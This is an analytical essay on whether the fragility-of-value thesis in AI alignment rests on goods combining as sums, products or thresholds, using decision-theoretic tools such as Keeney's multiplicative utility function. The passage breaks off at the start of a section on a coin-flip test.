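# Is Human Value Fragile Because Its Parts Multiply? Sums, Products and the Loss of a Single Good

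## The fragility claim and the ways goods can combine

The fragility of value is the thesis that human value has several dimensions and that, for more than one of them, losing that one alone would leave the future nearly worthless, however well everything else had gone. A dimension is one thing that makes an outcome better, such as novelty, knowledge or conscious enjoyment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the thesis in a 2009 blog essay. It has since become a common premise in arguments that an AI with almost the right goals could still cause a disaster. The thesis depends on how the several goods in an outcome combine into the value of the whole, an older question familiar to economists, decision analysts and moral philosophers.

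### The claim of 2009

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He said this claim relied on more of his earlier writing than any other.

Yudkowsky was answering an imagined cosmopolitan who is content to leave the galaxy to beings quite unlike us who find great value in their own pursuits. He was content with that too, and expected to see strange beings trading unimaginable goods if things go right. But he argued that such a civilisation would not arise unless someone aimed at it, because most possible minds do not share the preferences that make it attractive to us. His stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that always takes whichever action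 leads to the most paperclips and has no reason to spare anything else.

Few readers would expect much good from a paperclip maximiser, whose values are far from human ones. The essay's more surprising examples are minds that come very close. The first has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the aversion to doing the same thing again and again. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. The second has the right human feelings but lacks the idea that they should answer to anything outside itself, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third values everything people value except subjective experience, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this third kind of agent was possible.

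From these cases he drew the conclusion that gave the essay its title, that human value has more than one dimension where "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null", though not every single loss would have this effect. Earlier the same month, *In Praise of Boredom* had made a slightly weaker claim, that losing any one of three qualities (sympathy, boredom and consciousness) would remove "most of the expected value of the Future". By boredom he meant a preference for a steady supply of activities that still have something new to teach. This is narrower than a dislike of repetition, because it applies only to activities at a level somewhere between breathing and learning from evidence, neither of which anyone needs to tire of.

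*Value is Fragile* does not set out its full defence, which Yudkowsky said ran through three-quarters of his posts on the blog. The parts he sketched mostly explain why other minds would lack human values and would not acquire them later. For instance, evolution gave people a taste for novelty as an end in itself, whereas an efficient machine would explore only as long as exploring was useful and would then exploit the best option it had found. These explanations bear on whether a good would go missing. The essay relies on the three cases, and on the reader's reaction to them, for the further claim that one missing good would make all the others worthless.

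### Complexity and fragility

Writers often conflate the fragility claim with a claim about complexity. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a reference page from the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, defines both. Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program able to reproduce them would be long, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. As evidence, the page reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to want for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation, which do not obviously reduce to one another. Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Fake Utility Functions*, writing that a utility function need not be simple and can contain any number of terms.

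On the same page, fragility is the thesis that losing even a small part of our values could produce an outcome that most people today would reject. The page compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number, where getting nine digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they meant to call.

The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because a phone number is useless unless every digit is there. But a shopper who comes home with nine of the ten things on a shopping list still has most of the week's food. A full list of human values could be as long and irregular as Frankena's, and losing one of them might still remove only part of the total value.

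Decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by putting numbers on their preferences, supplies a real case of complexity without fragility. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes and added up the results. When the weights on 134 attributes add up to one, the average attribute carries less than 1% of the total, so a system that failed completely on a typical one would keep more than 99% of its score. A simple rule can also be fragile. If value is the amount of conscious life multiplied by the amount of novelty, losing either factor reduces value to zero.

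So the length of the list settles little. What matters is the rule that turns the list into a verdict on the whole.

### Value functions and additive separability

A value function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Smith and Dyer borrow a textbook example of a young doctor choosing where to work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The order of the numbers shows which cities she prefers, and the gaps between them show how strongly. Moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

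When an outcome has several dimensions, the value function has to work on all of them at once. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, who credit Yudkowsky with this use of "fragile", write the value of a world x as

f(x) = U(L₁(x), L₂(x), …, Lₙ(x)).

Each L measures how much of one attribute the world contains, and U combines these measurements into a single number. The dispute about fragility is largely about the shape of U.

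The most common choice is a sum. A value function is additively separable when it is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one dimension only:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its dimension to 1 at the best, and the weights λ are positive and add up to one. Smith and Dyer call this the standard model in applied work. They say it is justified for three or more dimensions by mutual preferential independence, which means that the way a person trades some dimensions off against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. Someone who would give up a little comfort for a little more knowledge should accept the same trade whether her friendships are flourishing or failing.

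Yudkowsky's unconscious agent illustrates how this condition could fail. People who value discovery and novelty have views about how much of one to give up for the other. If they also think that neither has any value in a world where nobody is conscious, they should be indifferent to every such exchange in that world. Their trade-offs then depend on whether consciousness is present, so no sum can represent their preferences.

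### Complements and substitutes

Two goods are complements when each adds more value the more there is of the other, and substitutes when each adds less. A left shoe and a right shoe are complements, while two lamps in a small room are substitutes. Goods in a sum are neither. Suppose discovery rises from 0.5 to 1. In a sum that gives discovery a weight of one half, this adds 0.25 regardless of how much enjoyment there is. If value is discovery multiplied by enjoyment, the same rise adds 0.5 when enjoyment is 1, 0.1 when it is 0.2, and nothing when it is 0.

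The strongest kind of complementarity makes one good necessary for the others to have any value. Smith and Dyer use an example with this property, though for another purpose. In it, a person's true value function is q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is the number of years lived and u(c) is a positive quantity that grows with yearly consumption. An analyst who asks about each dimension separately will get sensible answers, but adding them up produces a function that can rank the options wrongly.

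The sum can go badly wrong by ranking zero years of life above ten. In the example, health ranges from 0.2 to 1 and life from 0 to 50 years. If consumption is fixed and health and length of life have equal weight, ten years at a health level of 0.4 score 0.35, while zero years at perfect health score 0.50.

Whether goods are complements also depends on the scale used to measure value. Taking logarithms turns the same function into a sum, ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), which ranks outcomes exactly as the product does as long as every level is above zero. On the logarithmic scale, the goods are no longer complements. A claim that two goods are complements must therefore specify a scale, and rankings alone do not determine one. Smith and Dyer set the scale using judgments about which of two improvements is bigger. Choices between gambles can also be used to set one.

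Zero is the exception because it has no logarithm. If health stops mattering when life has no length, it stops mattering on every scale that keeps the person's ranking, so a strict necessary condition is a fact about the ranking itself. Softer claims, such as that a future with very little novelty loses 90% of its value, have no meaning until someone defines what the percentages measure.

### Sum, product and minimum

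Three simple rules cover many of the ways goods can combine. In the examples here, each rule combines three dimensions, each measured from 0, where the good is wholly absent, to 1, where there is as much of it as possible. The weighted sum multiplies each level by its weight and adds the results; with weights of one third each, it is the ordinary average. The product multiplies the three levels. The minimum is the lowest of the three levels.

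Suppose an outcome is perfect on two dimensions and lacks the third, so the levels are 1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67, so the outcome keeps two-thirds of full value. The product is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and the minimum is also 0, so under either of those rules the outcome has no value.

| Levels of the three dimensions | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
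| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The residual value is the share of full value that remains when one dimension is at its worst and the others are at their best. Under a weighted sum, it equals one minus the weight of the missing dimension. Under the product and the minimum, it is zero whichever dimension is missing. The product and the minimum differ in the last row of the table, where every dimension falls somewhat short but none is missing. Moderate shortfalls compound in a product, so three levels of 0.8 give just over half of full value, while the minimum stays at 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use the product as their picture of how the value of the future depends on many factors.

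Moving the zero point of a dimension in the table adds the same constant to every weighted sum, which changes no comparison, but it can change how products compare. If a future without novelty still deserves a 0.2 on that dimension, the product in the second row is 0.2, so losing novelty does not remove all the value. The scale for whole outcomes also needs a zero point, such as extinction or an empty universe, that counts as having no value. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he wrote that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

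Other rules mix these three. Value could be the level of consciousness multiplied by a weighted sum of everything else. The loss of consciousness would then be fatal, while the loss of any other good would remove only its share of the value. This mixture may suit Yudkowsky better than a product over the whole list, since he denied that every loss would be fatal. Another mixture uses thresholds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that some dimensions of flourishing cannot be compensated for once they fall low enough, so no amount of entertainment offsets coercion or the loss of basic health. It recommends adding floors and vetoes to weighted sums, so that small losses can be offset but severe ones disqualify an outcome.

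Not every formal model of fragility relies on necessary conditions, either. Cross and colleagues require that more of any attribute always makes the world better, whatever the levels of the others. A product fails this requirement when one factor is zero, and a minimum fails it when the extra good is not the scarcest one. The disasters in that part of their paper come from an optimiser that gives weight to every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates.

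Yudkowsky's essay doesn't specify a rule for combining goods. A reader who finds the endlessly repeated experience in one of his three cases worthless has some reason to reject a plain sum with modest weights. But several other rules are consistent with that judgment, and they give different results when a good is scarce but not absent. It remains to be settled which rule the fragility claim depends on, and whether there is reason to believe that human value follows it.

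## Three readings of the claim: necessary conditions, complements and heavy weights

At least three kinds of value function can make the loss of one good look fatal to a future's value. The good may be a condition that a future has to meet before anything else in it counts. It may be one of several complements, so that losing it scales down the value of all the others. Or value may be an ordinary sum in which that good carries most of the weight. All three assign about the same value to a future that lacks only that good and is otherwise perfect, but they differ once a second good is considered.

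### The formulas

Take a future with three dimensions, A, B and C, at levels a, b and c between 0 and 1. On the necessary-conditions reading, some of the dimensions have thresholds. If A and B are the critical ones, then

V = c if a ≥ t and b ≥ t, and V = 0 otherwise.

Here c stands for everything else of value, which could be a weighted sum of many goods. In this simple version, raising A above its threshold t adds no value. The threshold might be low, so that a little novelty is enough, or close to the maximum.

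On the complements reading, each dimension scales the rest:

V = [r + (1 − r)a] × [r + (1 − r)b] × [r + (1 − r)c].

Each bracket ranges from r, the residual value, when its dimension is absent, to 1, when its dimension is at its best. If r is 0.1, losing a dimension removes 90% of the value the others would have produced. If r is zero, the formula becomes the plain product, and every dimension is also a necessary condition.

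On the heavy-weights reading, value is a sum with very unequal terms, for example

V = 0.9a + 0.05b + 0.05c.

The table gives the value left after various losses from a perfect future, with t at 0.3 and r at 0.1.

| Reading | A halved | A lost | B lost | A and B lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary conditions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complements | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Heavy weights | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

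If t were above one half, halving A would already reduce the first row to zero. The other two rows are identical in the first two columns, so varying just one good, such as A, while the rest stay perfect can't distinguish complements from heavy weights. Losing B does distinguish them, because it is as bad as losing A under the complements formula but hardly matters under the sum.

This is why it matters that Yudkowsky claimed more than one fatal loss. A single one would be compatible with a lopsided sum.

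### Why a sum has room for only one fatal loss

Suppose that a perfect future has a value of 1 and that this is a sum of contributions: α from A, β from B, and γ from everything else. Suppose also that no contribution is ever negative. Losing A leaves β + γ, and losing B leaves α + γ. If each loss leaves at most a share r of the total, then

β + γ ≤ r and α + γ ≤ r.

Adding the two inequalities gives α + β + 2γ ≤ 2r. Since α + β + γ = 1, we have 1 + γ ≤ 2r, and since γ is not negative, r must be at least 1/2. This bound reflects the fact that two shares of the same whole cannot both be bigger than half of it.

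With three critical dimensions the limit is tighter. Their contributions add up to at most 1, so the amounts left after each single loss add up to at least 3 − 1 = 2, and the largest is at least 2/3. In general, with k critical dimensions, there is at least one whose loss leaves at least 1 − 1/k of the value, which is 90% for ten dimensions. A sum therefore becomes less fragile as the list of supposedly indispensable goods grows.

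A defender of the sum could reply that the absence of a good is sometimes bad in itself, so contributions can be negative. Let each of three goods contribute 1/3 when present and −2/3 when absent. Losing any one of them then gives 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0, so each loss is fatal even though the function is perfectly separable. But a future without any of the three scores −2, which makes it twice as bad as the perfect future is good. A universe of paperclips has no sympathy, novelty or consciousness in it, but neither does an empty universe, which is a natural choice for the zero point. Yudkowsky called the paperclip universe valueless, and LessWrong's entry on the subject describes the expected result of a badly built AI as "a dull, boring loss" that need not involve any attempt to be evil. Neither description fits a future far worse than nothing. The proof needs to assume only that losing all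 the critical goods together leaves the universe no worse than zero, and that nothing else in it has negative value.

Another reply is that the remaining goods may turn bad once one is missing. Cunning and a taste for adventure might improve a civilisation that has sympathy but make one without it more dangerous. This is plausible, and it would allow the loss of any one of several goods to be fatal. But the contribution of adventure would then depend on how much sympathy there is, which violates separability and so means giving up the sum.

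A better defence is that each omission in Yudkowsky's cases may destroy several goods at once. The proof assumes that B and everything else stay at their best when A disappears. But a mind without boredom that replays one experience for ever has lost novelty and presumably most discovery, adventure and new friendship too. Suppose ten goods have a weight of 0.1 each, and leaving boredom out of a mind's goals eventually destroys eight of them. The sum falls to 0.2. Leaving out something else might destroy a different eight. Value could then be additive and still be very sensitive to what goes into a mind's goals.

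Yudkowsky's unconscious agent is the hardest of his cases to explain in this way, because he stipulates that it goes on making genuine discoveries. If discovery has a weight of its own, those discoveries count at full value on an additive view. Someone who thinks they are worthless can keep the sum by listing only *enjoyed* discovery, as a single item, but discovery and enjoyment are then complements within that item.

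### What the two essays support

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote that more than one possible blow would shatter all value. If each blow removes one good and leaves the rest alone, this rules out a sum of non-negative terms. He also wrote that "not every single blow" would do so, which rules out a plain product over the whole list. That leaves a critical group of at least two dimensions, and a rule for the others under which losing one does not destroy all value.

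The milder claim in *In Praise of Boredom*, that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy "most" of the expected value, also conflicts with a non-negative sum. If "most" means more than half, no two qualities can both meet that standard, and with three, at least one must contribute a third of the value or less. *Value is Fragile* gives a slightly different list, with no case about sympathy but one about feelings that correspond to nothing outside the mind. Together, the two essays name four critical dimensions, and in a non-negative sum at least one of the four could be lost with three-quarters or more of the value remaining.

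Yudkowsky was writing there about expected value, which averages over possible futures according to how likely they are, so a causal explanation is also possible. A civilisation without sympathy might be much more likely to destroy itself. Losing sympathy would then remove most of the expected value even if goods simply add up, because the other goods would probably be lost too.

Uncertainty about the weights does not help the sum in the same way. Someone who believes that exactly one of three goods matters, and that each is equally likely to be the one, should expect to lose only a third of the value if any one of them is lost. Uncertainty about whether a good is a necessary condition is different. Someone who is 70% confident that nothing matters without consciousness, and who thinks its loss would otherwise matter little, should expect to lose about 70% of the value if consciousness is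 lost. The same person could say this of novelty and of sympathy too. This would reconcile "null" in one essay with "most" in the other, though Yudkowsky does not say he had it in mind.

In the same sentence of *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky also makes the converse point that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few qualities. Wanting to be friends doesn't measure value, but the remark fits badly with a rule that makes every human value indispensable, because such aliens might have nothing resembling human music, humour or romance. He also called making his short list a fool's errand, partly because nobody knows how losing a single emotion would change our moral categories. That point concerns how values depend on one another in human psychology, and it would hold under any of the formulas.

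In discussing boredom, he also imagines aliens who tire of things much faster than we do and never play the same game long enough to get good at it. He wrote that their civilisation would be needlessly chaotic and lower in quality from our point of view, but he did not call it worthless. Wanting somewhat too much novelty, at least, seems to reduce value by degrees.

Some of the best evidence for complements is in the grammar of *Value is Fragile*. Near the end, Yudkowsky describes a civilisation that his readers would presumably prefer to paperclips. Its sentient beings have enjoyable experiences that are not the same experience repeated and that are bound to something besides a sequence of pleasant feelings. Each phrase qualifies the one before it, so the description presents sentience, enjoyment, variety and contact with the world as features of the same lives. If value were a sum, each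 could occur without the others and still count in full.

Heavy weights fit this picture poorly for another reason. Suppose value is a weighted sum of the amounts of each good, and resources are limited. The best plan is then to put all of them into whichever good gives the most value per unit of resource. If a tonne of matter yields nine units of value as ecstatic experience and one unit as anything else, every tonne that goes to friendship or art loses eight units, so the ideal future would leave out most of the goods on the list. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post from the same online community, argues that complex values can lead to simple futures, and a lopsided sum is one way they could. Diminishing returns on each good would bring back some variety. But Yudkowsky's good future, with its strange beings trading in unimaginable goods, doesn't look like the result of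 one dominant term.

The heavy-weights idea also appears in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, which considers whether the goods that are best per unit of resource are far better than almost all others. If they are, most possible futures might lack them and be close to worthless by comparison. The paper treats this as one of three arguments for dividing futures into those of near-zero value and those of high value, and finds that none gives strong support for the division. Even if the argument worked, value would be fragile mainly to the loss of those few best goods, and we would have no reason to think that losing boredom and losing consciousness are each fatal.

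### The telephone number and the threshold

The comparison with a telephone number also appears in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which summarizes the outlook of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. There it illustrates the claim that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value. Read as a value function, the telephone number is the strictest of the rules, worth 1 when every digit is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made in 2009, when he allowed that some losses would not be fatal. The sentence after the comparison is weaker, referring only to "multiple dimensions" whose elimination would remove almost all value.

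The telephone-number comparison also holds for a reason that has little to do with how goods combine. Telephone companies assign numbers more or less arbitrarily, so neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people. A small error in a goal system's instructions could likewise lead to a completely different result, even if the value of that result were a plain sum.

A LessWrong Wiki article, edited by Yudkowsky and others, illustrates fragility with an exact description of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long. It suggests that an AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the AI has understood everything about a life well lived except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. Consciousness is a necessary condition in this example, but the 95% comes from counting bytes, and fifty missing bytes could delete one good entirely, garble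 several, or drop a detail that hardly matters.

*On the fragility of values* separates these possibilities with a toy model. It defines a friendly utility function U as the minimum of a hundred valued components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and V as the same function without autonomy. A machine that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so the world it makes scores about zero on U, a disastrous result even though V contains 99 of the 100 components. The harm is limited if the error is instead to add an unrelated term W, always between 0 and 1, to the full U. A machine that maximises U + W scores at most one unit lower on U than a machine that maximises U itself.

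Using the minimum also has odd consequences. One commenter on the post imagined thousands of interventions that would each multiply 999 components by a thousand while lowering the remaining one by 0.001%. If that one is already the scarcest, every intervention reduces total value under the minimum but enormously increases it under a product. Both rules make every component necessary, so agreeing that a good is necessary does not settle how to trade it off when it is merely scarce.

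In the version of the boredom case in MIRI's summary, the aliens have a much lower setting for boredom instead of none at all. They still use most of their computing power to replay one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. A partial error in the goal therefore causes an almost total loss of novelty in the world. This means we can't learn from this case what a future with half the ideal amount of novelty would be worth, which is where thresholds and complements differ most.

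The closest thing to an endorsement of thresholds is the remark that Friendly AI, the institute's name for AI with reliably good goals, is "more like a satisficing threshold" than a series of 10% improvements. Satisficing means aiming for good enough instead of the best. The same summary suggests that if two projects correctly derive an AI's goals from idealised human preferences, the results could be about equally good even if one team is 20% kinder. The reason seems to be that both teams would end up with roughly the same goals, which would apply just as well if value rose steadily with every good. So the threshold applies to the engineering task, and value itself may not level off above a certain point.

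### What the texts leave open

The other texts do not supply the rule that *Value is Fragile* leaves out, so every formula here is a reconstruction. The one that fits Yudkowsky's statements best is a weighted sum multiplied by several critical dimensions, and not by consciousness alone:

V = g₁(x₁) × g₂(x₂) × … × gₖ(xₖ) × (λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₘyₘ).

The x's are the levels of critical goods such as consciousness and novelty, and the y's are the levels of everything else. Each g is close to zero when its good is absent and equals 1 when there is plenty of it. His statements don't determine the shape of g in between. If it is a straight line from zero, a future with half the novelty keeps half its value. If it is a step, the same future keeps all of its value or none, depending on where the step is. Choices between gambles could in principle help find the shape, but these texts contain none.

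They also leave it unclear whether "null" means exactly zero or only a small share. The difference could be large, because 1% of the value of a future that fills many galaxies might exceed the value of everything that has ever happened on Earth. Yudkowsky's remark that a future cut off from human values would probably be something "whose loss you wouldn't mourn" suggests that he meant zero, or something very near it. But he never compares his near misses with the paperclip universe. If consciousness and novelty are both strictly necessary for value, a universe that replays one superb experience for ever is worth no more than a universe of paperclips. Anyone who would prefer the replayed experience, even slightly, thinks that some value survives the loss of novelty.

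## How choices between gambles tell a sum from a product

Someone who prefers an endlessly replayed pleasure to a universe of paperclips has ranked two outcomes, but she hasn't measured the value of either. The replay might have half the value of a perfect future or a millionth of it. Choices between gambles can provide the scale of value she needs to decide between those figures. We also need such a scale to tell whether goods add or multiply, except when a good is missing altogether.

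### Why a ranking is not enough

Take two goods, enjoyment at level e and novelty at level n, and three people who score futures by different formulas:

- Ann uses e × n.
- Ben uses ln e + ln n.
- Cora uses −1 ÷ (e × n).

Ben's sum is the logarithm of Ann's product, and Cora's score also rises whenever Ann's does, so all three agree about every pair of futures in which both levels are above zero. Abbas (2010) points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that when nothing is uncertain, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same choices.

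A ranking can still rule out particular sums. The plain average of the two levels gives the same score to a future at (0.9, 0.1) and a future at (0.5, 0.5), but Ann, Ben and Cora all prefer the balanced one. Abbas objects to weighted sums for a similar reason. The extra wealth needed to make up for a loss of air depends on how much air is left, but a weighted sum keeps the rate of exchange constant. This objection applies only to sums whose terms are linear. In a sum like Ben's, each further loss of air lowers the total more as the air runs out, so a good can have extremely high value in a sum when it is scarce.

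The agreement ends at zero, which has no logarithm. Ben can't repair his formula by replacing ln 0 with some very low number, because a future with no enjoyment and plenty of novelty would then outscore one with no enjoyment and little novelty, while Ann scores both zero. Preferences between certain outcomes can therefore reveal a strict necessary condition, but only if they cover a future with exactly none of the good, since Ben's sum can still match Ann's ranking at a level of 0.001.

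### A scale with extinction at zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles. Let B be a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and let E be extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity. E has a value of 0 and B has a value of 1. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of B and chance 1 − p of E.

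This gives a definite meaning to the statement that a future without novelty keeps 10% of full value. Getting that future for certain would be exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Yudkowsky's word "null", read strictly, is a much stronger claim. If the replayed pleasure is worth exactly nothing, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the replay for certain.

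Futures worse than extinction need a different gamble, because even the smallest chance of B, with extinction otherwise, is better than they are. Instead, one can find the chance q of B at which a gamble between B and the bad future is exactly as good as extinction. The bad future then has a value of −q ÷ (1 − q). For example, if q is 1/2, its value is −1.

The scale exists only if judgments about which gambles are better obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Any two gambles must be comparable, and the comparisons must not form a cycle. If one outcome is better than a second and worse than a third, some gamble between the second and third must be exactly as good as the first. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, must not reverse their order. Moorhouse and MacAskill call comparability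 "a very substantive assumption", because some reasonable moral views hold that certain outcomes can't be compared.

For views that satisfy the axioms, anyone may choose a different zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once two outcomes have their numbers, all the others are fixed. Taking logarithms can therefore change how a formula ranks gambles. Ann and Ben rank futures the same way when those futures are certain to happen, but if their formulas are meant to measure value by gambles, they disagree about which gambles are better. The axioms also rule out Ben's formula at zero. If a future without novelty had a value of minus infinity, any risk of it, however small, would outweigh any improvement, and no gamble between that future and a better one could be exactly as good as an outcome in between.

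### Conditions on trades and on gambles

Decision analysts use several independence conditions to work out what form a value function must take. Smith and Dyer justify sums with preferential independence, which requires that the rate at which someone trades one good for another not depend on the levels of the other goods. This condition applies only to trades between outcomes that are certain.

Utility independence concerns gambles on one good while the others stay fixed. Suppose someone thinks a guaranteed novelty level of 0.4 is as good as a coin flip between 0 and 1. If she thinks so at every level of enjoyment, and her ranking of all other gambles on novelty doesn't change with enjoyment either, then novelty is utility independent of enjoyment. She may still care much more about novelty when there is plenty of enjoyment, as long as she ranks the gambles in the same order. Sums and products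 therefore both satisfy utility independence as long as every level is above zero.

Additive independence is much more restrictive. It applies to gambles on several goods at once and requires that only the separate odds of each good matter. If enjoyment and novelty each have a 50% chance, it must make no difference whether they tend to occur together or apart. Only utility functions that are sums meet this condition.

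Even utility independence is a strong assumption. Abbas points out that, for health and wealth, it would mean our attitude to medical gambles never changes with our wealth. He describes a cancer patient for whom having no consumption, or no quality of life, is as bad as any outcome could be, so both goods are necessary. But the patient is more averse to gambling with quality of life when poor than when rich, so utility independence fails, and so does the simple product. At half the maximum of both goods, the patient's utility is about 0.33, whereas multiplying the separate utilities of the two levels gives about 0.30. Showing that several goods are necessary therefore doesn't establish that they multiply.

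### Keeney's formula and the residual value

Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, found conditions under which a utility function has to be either a sum or a kind of product. The number of conditions equals the number of goods, and each one concerns trades between only two goods or gambles on only one. For ten goods, it is enough to check nine pairs for preferential independence and one good for utility independence. Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made the result a standard tool of decision analysis. The function has the form

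1 + kU = (1 + k·k₁u₁) × (1 + k·k₂u₂) × … × (1 + k·kₙuₙ).

Each uᵢ measures one good, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and U measures the whole outcome, from 0 when every good is at its worst to 1 when every good is at its best. The constant kᵢ is the value of U when good i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. If kᵢ is 0.1, having that good alone for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of every good at its best and a nine-in-ten chance of every good at its worst.

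The constant k measures how the goods interact. With two goods, multiplying out the brackets, subtracting 1 and dividing by k gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂.

If k is positive, the last term is a bonus for having both goods together, and the goods are complements. If k is negative, the term is a penalty, and the goods are substitutes. As k approaches 0, the term vanishes, so the formula for k = 0 is the weighted sum U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂.

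The kᵢ determine k, so nobody has to judge it directly. Setting every good to its best level makes U equal to 1, so k must satisfy 1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) × … × (1 + k·kₙ). If the kᵢ, the values of the goods taken singly, add up to less than 1, some of the value of the perfect outcome comes only from the combination, and k is positive. If they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0, and if they add up to exactly 1, k is 0.

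The residual value follows in two steps. A perfect outcome has a factor of 1 + k·kᵢ for every good. Losing good i reduces its factor to 1 and leaves the other factors alone, so the residual value R satisfies

1 + kR = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + k·kᵢ).

Solving for R gives

R = (1 − kᵢ) ÷ (1 + k·kᵢ).

When k is 0, this is one minus the weight of the missing good, as it should be for a sum. A positive k makes the denominator larger than 1 and the residual value smaller.

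Suppose there are three goods and each alone is worth 0.1 of full value. Then 1 + k = (1 + 0.1k)³, which gives k ≈ 15.4. The residual value when one good is missing is 0.9 ÷ 2.54, so a future with two of the goods achieves about 0.35 of full value, compared with 0.1 for a future with just one. The table repeats the calculation for other values of kᵢ.

| Value of each good alone (kᵢ) | k | Value left after losing one good |
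|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 846 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | about 985,000 | 0.01 |

If losing any one of the three goods removes 99% of the value, each loss divides the value by roughly a hundred, so a future with only one good left must be worth about a ten-thousandth of the perfect future. The fragility claim requires much more than moderate complementarity. Keeney's formula approaches the pure product as every kᵢ goes to zero and k grows without bound.

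The formula for complements in which each factor runs from r to 1 also belongs to Keeney's family. With three goods and r = 0.1, it corresponds to k = 999. The only difference is the zero point, since losing all three goods leaves a value of 0.001 under this formula and exactly 0 on Keeney's scale.

### Where zero sits and what the formula leaves out

In other cases the zero point matters more. Keeney's zero is the outcome with every good at its worst, while Moorhouse and MacAskill's is extinction, and these need not be equally good. Let z be the value, on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, of a future with none of the goods. A future that scores U on Keeney's scale then has a value of z + (1 − z)U on theirs. In the example above, losing one of the three goods leaves a value of 0.35 if a future with none of them is exactly as good as extinction (z = 0), about 0.03 if it is worse (z = −0.5),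 and about 0.48 if it is somewhat better (z = 0.2).

Two people could therefore agree completely about how goods interact and still disagree about whether losing one good destroys nearly all value, because only one of them thinks an empty universe is better than a universe with none of the goods. The sign of k is the same for both, since moving the zero point or changing the unit can't turn complements into substitutes.

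Keeney's formula also uses only one k for all the goods, so all pairs are complements, all pairs are substitutes, or no pair interacts. This excludes the mixed rule in which consciousness multiplies a weighted sum of everything else. Suppose value is consciousness times the average of discovery and friendship. Without any friendship, full consciousness with half of the possible discovery is as good as half consciousness with full discovery, because both score 0.25. With full friendship, the first combination scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.5. The trade between consciousness and discovery depends on the level of friendship, so preferential independence fails.

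Keeney and Raiffa had a more flexible formula for such cases, which Abbas calls the multilinear form. It requires only that each single good be utility independent of the rest, and it has a separate constant for every combination of goods. The mixed rule fits this form. But the number of judgments needed grows quickly, since three goods need seven constants and ten goods need 1,023.

Goods that can turn into evils are a harder problem for products. If enjoyment can fall below zero into suffering, its factor may become negative, and increases in the other goods then make the outcome worse. This is sometimes right, because when average wellbeing is negative, adding more people with that average makes things worse. But it seems wrong for beauty or knowledge, which don't obviously become bad because people are suffering. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* considers the additive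 form, the multiplicative form and a more general one, and proves that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either preferences over some of the goods reverse or the function must be additive. Claims that goods multiply are therefore safest for goods with a natural floor, as novelty and consciousness seem to have.

### The coin-flip test

A choice between two coin flips can test whether two goods are complements. On the matched coin, heads brings both enjoyment and novelty, and tails brings neither. On the split coin, heads brings only enjoyment, and tails brings only novelty. Each good has a 50% chance on either coin, so the coins differ only in whether the goods arrive together.

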